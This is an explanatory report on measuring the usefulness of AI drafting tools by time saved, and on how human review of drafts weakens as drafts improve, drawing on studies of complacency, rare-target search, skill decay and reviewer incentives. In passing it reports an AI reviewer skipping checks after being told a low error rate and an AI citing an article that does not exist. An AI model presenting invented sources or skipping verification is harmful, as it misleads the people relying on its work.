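# Time Saved as a Measure of AI Usefulness, and What Happens to Human Review

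## How time saved is calculated and what it leaves out

In draft-and-review work, an AI system produces a draft and a person checks, corrects and approves it. Doctors, translators, programmers and content moderators all do some of their work this way. In a typical case, an AI scribe records a medical visit and drafts the note. The doctor reads the draft, fixes what is wrong and signs it, which makes the note the doctor's own account of the visit. Vendors and employers commonly judge such tools by the time they save. Since checking takes time, a doctor who checks less appears to gain more from the scribe.

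Whether the time saved by checking less is a real gain depends on the errors a fuller check would have caught, which a count of minutes doesn't measure. Comparing two ways of working requires measuring both the time each takes and the errors that get through.

### Counting the minutes

Time saved is the time a task takes without AI minus all the time a person spends on it with AI, including checking. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, counts the time experts working with AI spend on setup, prompting, monitoring, review, correction and waiting for output.

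Time saved can mislead even when the count includes checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who ask the same model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes after 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes after six. By the definition above, the careful analyst saved 56 minutes and the other saved 84, although the second brief still has two wrong figures. Lijo calls this the "stopwatch" view of time saved and prefers a "ledger" view, which treats the extra 28 minutes as a loan to be set against whatever trouble the wrong figures cause the person who eventually finds them. The careless analyst comes out ahead because checking time is counted; without it, the two would have roughly tied.

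### Counting the errors

The draft error rate, written *p*, is the share of AI drafts that contain an error that matters. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of those erroneous drafts in which the reviewer detects and corrects the error. Multiplying *p* by the share the reviewer misses gives the remaining error rate, the share of approved work that still contains an error:

remaining error rate = *p*(1 − *d*)

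If one draft in ten has an error and the reviewer catches half of them, one approved document in twenty still has an error. This calculation assumes that the reviewer's corrections are right and that the reviewer never introduces an error by changing something that was already correct.

Neither quantity is fixed for a given tool. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes, but on a sample, the share ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard of proof, so a *p* of 10% means little until someone specifies which errors count.

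How often reviewers catch errors depends on the kind of error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent the draft never mentions. A lawyer can look up a citation, but finding a missing precedent means redoing the research the tool was meant to do, because nothing in the draft points to it. A doctor checking a draft visit note for omissions is somewhat better placed because they were at the visit, but only for as long as they remember it.

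*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that human oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Judging review by its catch rate fits this definition. A signature on a note doesn't show that the signer checked it for errors.

### A ten-minute note

Suppose a note takes 10 minutes to write by hand. A doctor with a scribe can check the draft carefully, which takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors, or skim it, which takes 1 minute and catches 20%. These numbers are invented and exclude time spent making corrections.

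| Drafts with an error (*p*) | Kind of check | Minutes saved per note | Catch rate (*d*) | Signed notes still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Careful, 4 minutes | 6 | 80% | 2% |
| 10% | Quick, 1 minute | 9 | 20% | 8% |
| 2% | Careful, 4 minutes | 6 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 2% | Quick, 1 minute | 9 | 20% | 1.6% |

With the worse drafts, the quick reader saves 50% more time than the careful one but signs four times as many wrong notes. An employer who looks only at time saved will conclude that the quick reader uses the tool better.

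Then the drafts improve and *p* falls to 2%. A quick read now leaves 1.6% of notes wrong, fewer than careful checking left when the drafts were worse. A doctor who has stopped checking carefully now produces better notes than before, and faster, so a decline in checking isn't necessarily a failure. Careful checking would still leave fewer notes wrong, 0.4%, but the extra three minutes per note now prevent 1.2 errors per hundred notes, down from 6.

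Even with a better scribe, more errors can get through if the number of notes rises. A clinic that carefully checks 100 drafts at the old error rate lets 2 errors through. If it puts 500 notes through the better scribe and gives each a quick read, 8 get through. Careful checks would keep the number at 2 but take 2,000 minutes of doctors' time instead of 500. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a review agency, in which applications triple, the error rate halves, and harmful approvals rise by half. How bad the clinic's 8 errors are depends on where the other 400 notes came from. If doctors used to write them by hand and made an error in, say, 3% of them, the clinic had 14 wrong notes before and has 8 now. If the tool's speed allowed 400 additional visits, the clinic has gained those visits and 6 more wrong notes.

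### What an error has to cost

Choosing between the careful check and the quick read requires an estimate, in minutes, of the harm an error would do. In the example, preventing one error takes 50 minutes of extra checking with the worse drafts and 250 minutes with the better ones. Lijo uses the same kind of division to compare work done with and without AI. The result, which Lijo calls the break-even defect cost, is the harm from a missed error, in minutes, above which the faster way of working is no longer worthwhile. A wrong date for a follow-up appointment probably takes less than 250 minutes to put right, but the harm from a wrong dose may be equivalent to far more.

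Lijo also calculates the figure for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% answered correctly. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% answered correctly. They saved 11.5 minutes on average but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the tool saved time overall only if catching and correcting each extra wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time. The data do not show why the consultants with GPT-4 did worse. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged, reasonably, that an experimental task mattered little.

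Lijo uses a simple model to work out when a reviewer should stop checking. It treats checking as a search. If the draft contains an error, the reviewer needs *κ* minutes on average to find it, and the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*). An error takes *R* minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it, and uses up *c* minutes later if not. Each further minute of checking is worth less than the one before, because the reviewer is more likely to have already found any error. To minimise total minutes, including those a missed error takes later, the reviewer should stop when the chance that the draft contains an uncaught error has fallen to *κ*/(*c* − *R*). If *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, that chance is about 0.85%.

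If *p* is below 0.85%, the draft is not worth checking. Otherwise, the ideal reviewer checks just long enough to bring the remaining error rate down to 0.85%, whatever the value of *p*. Better drafts therefore save time but don't lower the final error rate until they are good enough to go unchecked. The exact result depends on the assumed shape of the search, and Lijo finds that it fails for other shapes. In practice, *p* has to be measured, and showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85% takes about 352 audited drafts of the same kind with no errors.

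### Whether published figures count checking

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) leaves checking out of its estimate of time saved. Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate, for each task, how long the user took and how long a professional would have needed without AI. On these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. The company acknowledges that it could not count work done outside the conversation, including the time people spent validating the output. By this method, the careful and the quick reader of the ten-minute note could be credited with the same saving. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company later halved its productivity estimates to allow for tasks at which Claude fails. That correction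 does not cover the time it takes to find out whether work has failed.

Other methods count some of the time people spend checking. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven technical staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with a coding agent as without one. It measures time spent with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, so half an hour of reading code without typing is not counted. METR treats the result as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people use the agent for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped.

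GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, shows how much review changes the estimate of time saved. OpenAI's 2025 announcement said that frontier models complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. The paper, *GDPval* (2025), also considers an expert who reviews the model's draft and does the task unaided if the draft is unsatisfactory. In Lijo's restatement, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft, which GPT-5 produces in about 4.5. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time per task is about 360 minutes, and the speedup is only 1.12 times. Even if every draft passed, the speedup could not exceed 3.6 times, because review alone takes more than a quarter as long as doing the task. The calculation also assumes that the expert's review misses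 nothing.

Surveys rely on respondents to work out their own time savings. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report that scientists save just under seven hours a week with AI and put most of it back into research. It is unclear whether the scientists had already subtracted the time they spent checking AI outputs. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes the seven hours as the average among researchers with "net time savings", which suggests that they had. But in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu tells Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which suggests that they had not. If so, a scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking keeps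 a little over five.

The seven hours are also self-reported, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Lijo notes that developers in an earlier METR trial misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. Hall adds that the researchers recruited their 637 scientists through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users of AI.

Estimates of hours spent with AI may leave out some of the checking. About 44% of the scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their main bottleneck had moved downstream, to stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu explains that verification in mathematics or computer science means reviewing a proof or code, while in the life sciences it means a test in a wet lab. AI can therefore save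 a scientist time on a hypothesis months before an experiment tests it.

### Edits, comments and the depth of review

None of these figures comes with a catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers find. Organisations that want to know how well their staff check drafts usually look instead at how thoroughly they check, called review depth, which they infer from evidence such as edits, comments or minutes spent. They also commonly use the acceptance rate, the share of drafts, or of their text, that people keep unchanged.

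The number of edits is a poor guide to how carefully a draft was reviewed, because a correct draft needs none. A careful reviewer of good drafts leaves the same record as one who signs without reading. Many edits are also matters of style, so a doctor can build up a long edit history by rephrasing every opening sentence and still miss a wrong dose. Even a count of genuine corrections settles little. In the ten-minute note example, a doctor who carefully checks the worse drafts corrects 8 notes in a hundred. That number falls to 1.6 if the drafts improve and the doctor stays careful, and to 2 if the drafts stay the same and the doctor starts reading quickly. The two counts are close, but 0.4% of signed notes are wrong in the first case and 8% in the second.

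Measuring review in minutes has a different weakness, because people check AI work in more than one place. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents draft before writing any code. Six described skimming the plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny. One of the six spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the resulting code line by line, which a log of time spent on plans would miss. Counting follow-up requests also misses some checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, find that scientists ask ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, but that figure cannot include checks made outside the chat, such as comparing an answer with a textbook.

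A falling catch rate on known errors would be evidence that review is eroding. One way to measure the catch rate is to insert known mistakes, called seeded errors, into drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. Another is to have an independent auditor examine approved work. Lijo recommends auditing work done with and without AI, using an auditor who does not know which is which. The errors must also stay comparable over time. If a better model stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to spot, and the catch rate will fall even if reviewers check the same way as before.

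Lijo ran a small experiment of this kind with an AI model as the reviewer. The drafts were briefs on company accounts, 30% of them with one wrong figure planted, and the reviewer could look up the true figures line by line. When Lijo told it the true error rate, none of the 40 finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. By the formula above, the catch rate fell from 100% to 25%. Lijo logged every lookup and found that the reviewer missed a planted error only when it hadn't looked up that line. The result isn't evidence about doctors, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

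## Why people catch fewer errors when errors are rare

In the ten-minute note, the doctor's choice between a careful check and a quick read determined the catch rate. The catch rate can also fall without anyone choosing it. As drafts improve, a reviewer's attention may move to other work, and errors may become so rare that the reviewer hardly expects one. A draft that looks finished may not seem to need checking. Over the years, a reviewer who seldom corrects anything may lose the ability to do so. A reviewer may also check less after judging, correctly, that better drafts need less checking. Several of these explanations can apply to the same person, and they call for different responses, such as more time for a distracted doctor or practice for one who has lost the skill.

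### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the empirical studies and attributes complacency to how people divide their attention. It occurs when people handle several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. For instance, a pilot busy flying by hand will look less often at gauges that a computer is already monitoring. Complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

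Parasuraman and Manzey connect complacency with automation bias, in which people rely on an imperfect decision aid instead of their own judgment. These people miss problems the aid doesn't flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

Draft-and-review work often involves competing tasks. A doctor signing a scribe's note may have a patient waiting, and the note already looks finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, which carry out many steps without direct human involvement, build competing tasks into the job, because the same person has to pursue a goal, approve the agent's actions, judge their accuracy and foresee what they might break. On this account, a reviewer with one draft to read and nothing else to do should be less prone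 to complacency. But it is uncertain how much of the effect carries over to reviewing AI drafts, because Parasuraman and Manzey wrote long before AI tools drafted clinical notes, and reading a text one has to sign is a more active task than glancing at a gauge.

### The rare-target effect

People can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even when there is no automated system to trust. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners view. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people became more willing to stop looking each time they correctly reported no target, until they were giving up in less time than it takes on average to find one.

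The searchers still let fewer targets through when targets were rare, even though they caught a smaller share of them. By the formula for the remaining error rate, they missed 3.5 targets per hundred images at the high frequency and 0.3 at the low one. They would have missed only 0.07 at the low frequency if they had kept catching 93%, so the drop in the catch rate cancelled part of the benefit of having fewer targets. The total rises only if the share people miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here targets became fifty times rarer and the share missed grew about fourfold.

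Fleck and Mitroff published the best-known challenge to this finding two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, in 1,400 displays of up to 18 objects. Only half the participants could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
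|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Without the correction key, the experiment reproduced the original result. With it, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. People also slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong. But each group had only ten people, and each person saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition. A real rise from 4% to 10% could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

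Fleck and Mitroff's explanation also limits what the finding implies for slower work. Participants answered in under three seconds on average, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which the rarity of disease had no significant effect on how accurately readers of medical images detected it. The participants in these experiments were more like a content moderator who decides in seconds than a doctor who reads a page of notes.

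Later work has found the effect outside the student laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says that trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards all show it. Haste is probably not the whole explanation. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, and forcing people to answer more slowly did not help. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may have waited before starting to search.

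Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how well people can tell targets from non-targets from how willing they are to report one. It uses the hit rate *H*, the share of targets that people report, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of target-free images in which they report one anyway. With *z* converting each rate to a position on the standard normal curve, the two measures are:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

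criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *c* means greater reluctance to say "present". For the participants who could not correct their answers, Fleck and Mitroff's average rates give a *d′* of about 3.7 at both the highest and the lowest tool frequency, while *c* rises from about 0.6 at the highest to about 1.4 at the lowest. These participants could tell a tool from a toy equally well at both frequencies, but they reported tools less readily when tools were rare. Both measures use only the final answers, so they do not show whether people doubted what they saw or pressed the key too soon.

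*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. The criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The paper also gives reasons to expect a smaller effect in ordinary work. The shift was larger when participants learned after every image whether they were right, and few reviewers of AI drafts ever learn this. Smaller studies reported larger effects, possibly because weak results went unpublished. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people start to include items they would once have left out of the category.

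Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined set the low frequency between 2% and 5%, and serious errors in a good tool's drafts may be rarer than that. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection falls roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points. The rarest items had extremely low detection rates.

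Lapses in attention may also contribute to this effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

### Drafts that look finished

A reviewer also takes cues from the draft itself. Reviewers look more closely at a note full of typing errors than they may at a fluent one with the right headings. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

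In its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for a similar pattern in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. It used AI classifiers to record which of 11 behaviours, such as checking a fact, each conversation showed. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

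These users were 9.7 percentage points more likely to refine the work rather than just take the first version. Across the whole sample, conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic suggests that polished work may seem to need no further questions, but also offers other explanations. Artifacts may come from tasks where factual precision matters less than appearance or function, such as designing an interface. Users may check them outside the chat, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague. This is a serious possibility, because people naturally test code and apps by using them. Users may also check a claim against what they already know without typing anything. Anthropic describes its findings as correlational, and it did not measure how many errors the artifacts contained or how many the users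 caught. A cleaner test would put the same errors into a polished draft and a rough one.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 36 people, comes closer to this. Each participant was given six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the error. In the other two it was wrong but passed the check, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality. Participants readily identified the visible failures. The hidden defects remained at the end of 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

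Two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, so rarity can't explain why participants missed errors. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the compulsory check, but in 23 the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. A participant who tested it with a cancelled charge would see nothing wrong, but testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the fault. Some defects were also much harder to fix than others. Participants fixed 75% in one task and 8% in another, so we can infer little about code in general from the overall rate.

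### Too little practice

Among the participants, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If programming skill needs practice, a tool that leaves people little to do could gradually make them catch fewer errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more routine work a machine takes over, the less prepared its operators are when it fails.

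Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, turn the idea into a model. A worker is less productive than the AI when the AI works but has to take over when it fails, which happens with probability *π*. The employer chooses *h*, the share of the work that goes through the worker instead of the AI alone. The worker's skill erodes in proportion to *γ*(1 − *h*), where *γ* is the rate of forgetting, and grows in proportion to *φhπ*, where *φ* is the rate of learning. Failures enter the learning term because they give the worker practice. Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which happens at:

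*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

As the AI fails less often, the worker has to take part in a larger share of the work. If people learn and forget at the same rate, that share is 77% when the AI fails 30% of the time, 91% when it fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) calls this the "reliability paradox" and roughly estimates the share for radiology at 92%. But the employer has less reason to pay for practice, because workers seldom have to take over from a more reliable AI. In the single-employer version of the model, the firm involves workers less if the AI will be more reliable in the future.

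The paradox depends on what people learn from. If they learned only from watching the AI do good work, the required share would be the same at every level of reliability. A junior doctor, for example, may learn something from reading hundreds of well-organised notes. The model also describes a worker who knows that the AI has failed, but a reviewer has to notice the failure in a draft that looks fine.

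*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models error detection in an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker. The organisation pays for the practice and training that maintain their skill. When the checker is better, extra human skill catches fewer additional errors while the checker is running, so the organisation pays for less practice and training. In a simulation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3%. But the organisation with the strong checker stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff used to the weak one. Retraining narrows the gap to six percentage points after ten periods.

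The organisation in this simulation foresees that skill will decline and bears the full loss from every missed error. Over a long run that includes the interruptions, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. Gan and Gan therefore caution that low reserves of skill need not reflect complacency. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the checker fails and whether an organisation can tolerate poor detection when it does.

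Both models assume that people lose skill this way, and the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that experienced doctors working without AI detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterward. Gan and Gan point out that an observational study like this cannot by itself separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. Bauer adds that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the drop and that the paper carries a correction.

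Evidence from aviation, which Gan and Gan also review, suggests that skills fade without practice. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a precise manual approach better than total flight experience did. Pilots who rely on cockpit automation also keep their hand control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, and checking a draft depends mostly on thinking. Newcomers may never acquire the skill. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library were worse at reading and debugging code without AI.

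### Checking less on purpose

Even an ideal reviewer would catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improved. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who stops checking once the chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.85% catches about 92% of errors when one draft in ten has an error, but only about 58% when one in fifty does.

The rare-target effect may be partly sensible as well. A person who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should report an error only when the evidence favours one by more than this ratio:

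(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

If missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm, a reviewer should report an error only when the evidence favours one by more than 1 to 1 if half the drafts are wrong, and by more than 99 to 1 if one in a hundred is. In that case, reviewers are right to be more reluctant to report errors when errors are rare. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio at a 1% error rate falls back to 1 to 1. A reviewer looking for dangerous doses should therefore need much less evidence than one looking for misplaced commas.

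People describe their own checking similarly. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. They said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time, uninterested in the task or confident in the AI. One examined the tool's work at first but relaxed after seeing it do well, saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another would not directly use AI output for high-priority work but accepted it more readily for other work.

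Some of these lapses were deliberate. One user called the habit "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only afterwards. One said that when very busy they might not realise they had stopped evaluating the output. Another noticed when the AI cited an article that did not exist. The same person could skip some checks knowingly and others without realising.

The interviews show that unnoticed lapses happen, but not how often. The researchers asked people to recall times when they accepted AI output without careful evaluation, which steered them towards reporting lapses. But people can't recall lapses that never came to light. Interviewees who believe they match their checking to the stakes may be right about the drafts they decided to skip, but they may not have checked the others as carefully as they thought.

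### Telling sensible adjustment from complacency

A falling catch rate can't show whether reviewers are sensible or complacent, because both kinds may catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve. A test that makes reviewers busier can't show this either, because complacency grows when tasks compete for attention, and a sensible reviewer also checks less when each minute is worth more.

Changing the stakes is a more informative test. If two kinds of draft contain errors equally often, a sensible reviewer will spend longer on the kind where an error does more harm. Another test is to change the error rate without warning, provided reviewers have some way to notice. A sensible reviewer keeps sampling drafts and checks more once errors turn up. Lijo's AI reviewer skipped most lookups when told that only 3% of drafts were wrong. That was a reasonable response to false information, so a fair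 test also has to ask reviewers what error rate they expect.

Participants in the coding experiment had little idea which drafts they had checked well enough, though people who adjust their checking sensibly should have some. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the hidden defect and 4.12 when they had not. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed them their results, participants fixed 51% of hidden defects in the second round, up from 28%. They were no more likely than before to do some extra checking, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they recognised it more often. This suggests that the first-round misses were not a considered choice, since learning about them should then have changed little. But practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the tasks had felt too low-stakes to deserve more effort.

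People may also stay careful only briefly after a failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single correct result is weak evidence that an agent has become reliable, so it does not justify relaxing that quickly. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, and participants did no better overall on hidden defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

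Gan and Gan propose a different test for lost skill, which gives reviewers new cases with answers that independent experts have settled and compares their performance with and without the automated aid. The test has to count false alarms, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. If a reviewer does well with enough time and a reason to try but misses errors in daily work, the cause is attention or choice, not lost skill.

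Checking less can also make sense for the reviewer but be bad for someone else. A doctor who skims a note saves time, while the patient bears much of the risk. In Gan and Gan's simulation with a checker of middling quality, an organisation that bears all the harm from missed errors keeps enough skill to detect 50% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 23% for one that bears only 30% of the harm. Organisations could pay people to stay vigilant, but Singh and colleagues cite work by Bastani and Cachon showing that this becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable.

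## Why pay and targets stop rewarding careful checking

A doctor who checks a draft note gives up minutes now to avoid trouble that may never come. Suppose that an error in a signed note costs the doctor the equivalent of *L* minutes on average, counting complaints, corrections and regret. A more thorough check is worthwhile for the doctor only if:

*p* × (gain in *d*) × *L* > extra minutes of checking

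For the ten-minute note, a careful check takes three minutes longer than a quick read and raises the catch rate by 60 percentage points. If a wrong note takes up 100 minutes of the doctor's time, the extra errors caught save an average of 6 minutes per note when 10% of drafts have an error, but only 1.2 minutes when 2% do. Skimming becomes the doctor's better choice when fewer than 5% of drafts have an error.

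The patient and the clinic also lose from a wrong note. If the total loss, including the doctor's, is 1,000 minutes, careful checking remains worthwhile until *p* falls to 0.5%. When *p* is between 0.5% and 5%, skimming is best for the doctor, but a careful check would be better for everyone together. This can happen even if the doctor is alert and knows the error rate exactly.

The switch to skimming can also make the signed notes worse. At a draft error rate of 6%, the doctor checks carefully and 1.2% of signed notes are wrong. If the rate falls to 4%, the doctor skims and 3.2% of signed notes are wrong. The draft error rate must fall to 1.5% before skimmed notes are as accurate as the carefully checked ones were.

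*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds the same kind of jump in a model where a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI unchecked. In the main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand. Suppose the worker cannot spot the AI's errors and doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort. If the AI succeeds 40% of the time, the worker would lose 4.9 units through extra failures by using it, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker loses only 1.4 units and saves 2 units of effort, so the worker uses the AI and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. Workers who are good at spotting errors can do better with the AI than without it.

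The model also includes the work of correcting errors. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, so finding one is worth less to the worker than the harm it prevents.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 15 cases, compared with 17 when working alone. A measure of time saved would include the faster reading but not the fewer full matches. The difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues do not present the exercise as a test of their theory.

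### Paying for correct work

An employer could try to encourage careful review by paying for correct work. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a problem with this that they called the human-AI contracting paradox. The employer can see whether approved work is right but not how carefully the reviewer read it. When drafts are nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything unread has almost the same record as a careful one and earns almost the same pay. The payment needed to make care worthwhile therefore rises as the AI improves.

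Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In the simplest case of their model, the reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches that share of the errors. Effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2, so each further bit of care costs more than the last. If the employer pays *R* for each correct draft, the reviewer chooses *e* to maximise:

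*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate *Rp* and cost at the rate *e*, so the reviewer chooses *e* = *Rp*, up to the maximum of 1. Keeping *e* at 0.5 requires a reward *R* of 5 when *p* is 10% and 50 when *p* is 1%.

In both cases, the effort is as bad for the reviewer as losing 0.125 units of pay. At the higher reward, the employer pays an average of 49.75 units per draft, and a reviewer who read nothing would still collect an average of 49.50. If each error does 50 units of harm, an effort of 0.5 is best for employer and reviewer together when *p* is 1%. That effort prevents 0.25 units of harm per draft, twice the burden on the reviewer, but no employer would pay nearly 50 units for that.

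If the employer instead leaves the reward at 5, effort falls as the drafts improve:

| Draft error rate (*p*) | Effort when *R* = 5 | Remaining error rate | *R* needed for *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0% | 2.5 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 3.75% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 5% | 5 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3.75% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% | 50 |

As the error rate in drafts falls from 20% to 10%, the approved work gets worse, because the reviewer's effort falls faster than the errors do. Below 10%, the approved work improves again, even though the reviewer's effort keeps falling.

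Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear reward for accuracy, the expected payment needed to keep a reviewer at a given level of effort is at least a constant divided by *p*. The result applies to a fixed sum for each correct draft, whether the employer checks every draft or a random sample. The proof assumes that the reviewer cares only about average pay, not about risk.

Their second result covers any rule that pays more for a better record of correct drafts, including bonuses for high overall accuracy, spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers. The payment still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but its guaranteed minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, more slowly than under linear rewards. For a reviewer indifferent to risk, that minimum doubles as *p* falls from 10% to 1%, while the minimum for linear rewards rises tenfold. The actual payment could be higher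 than either minimum.

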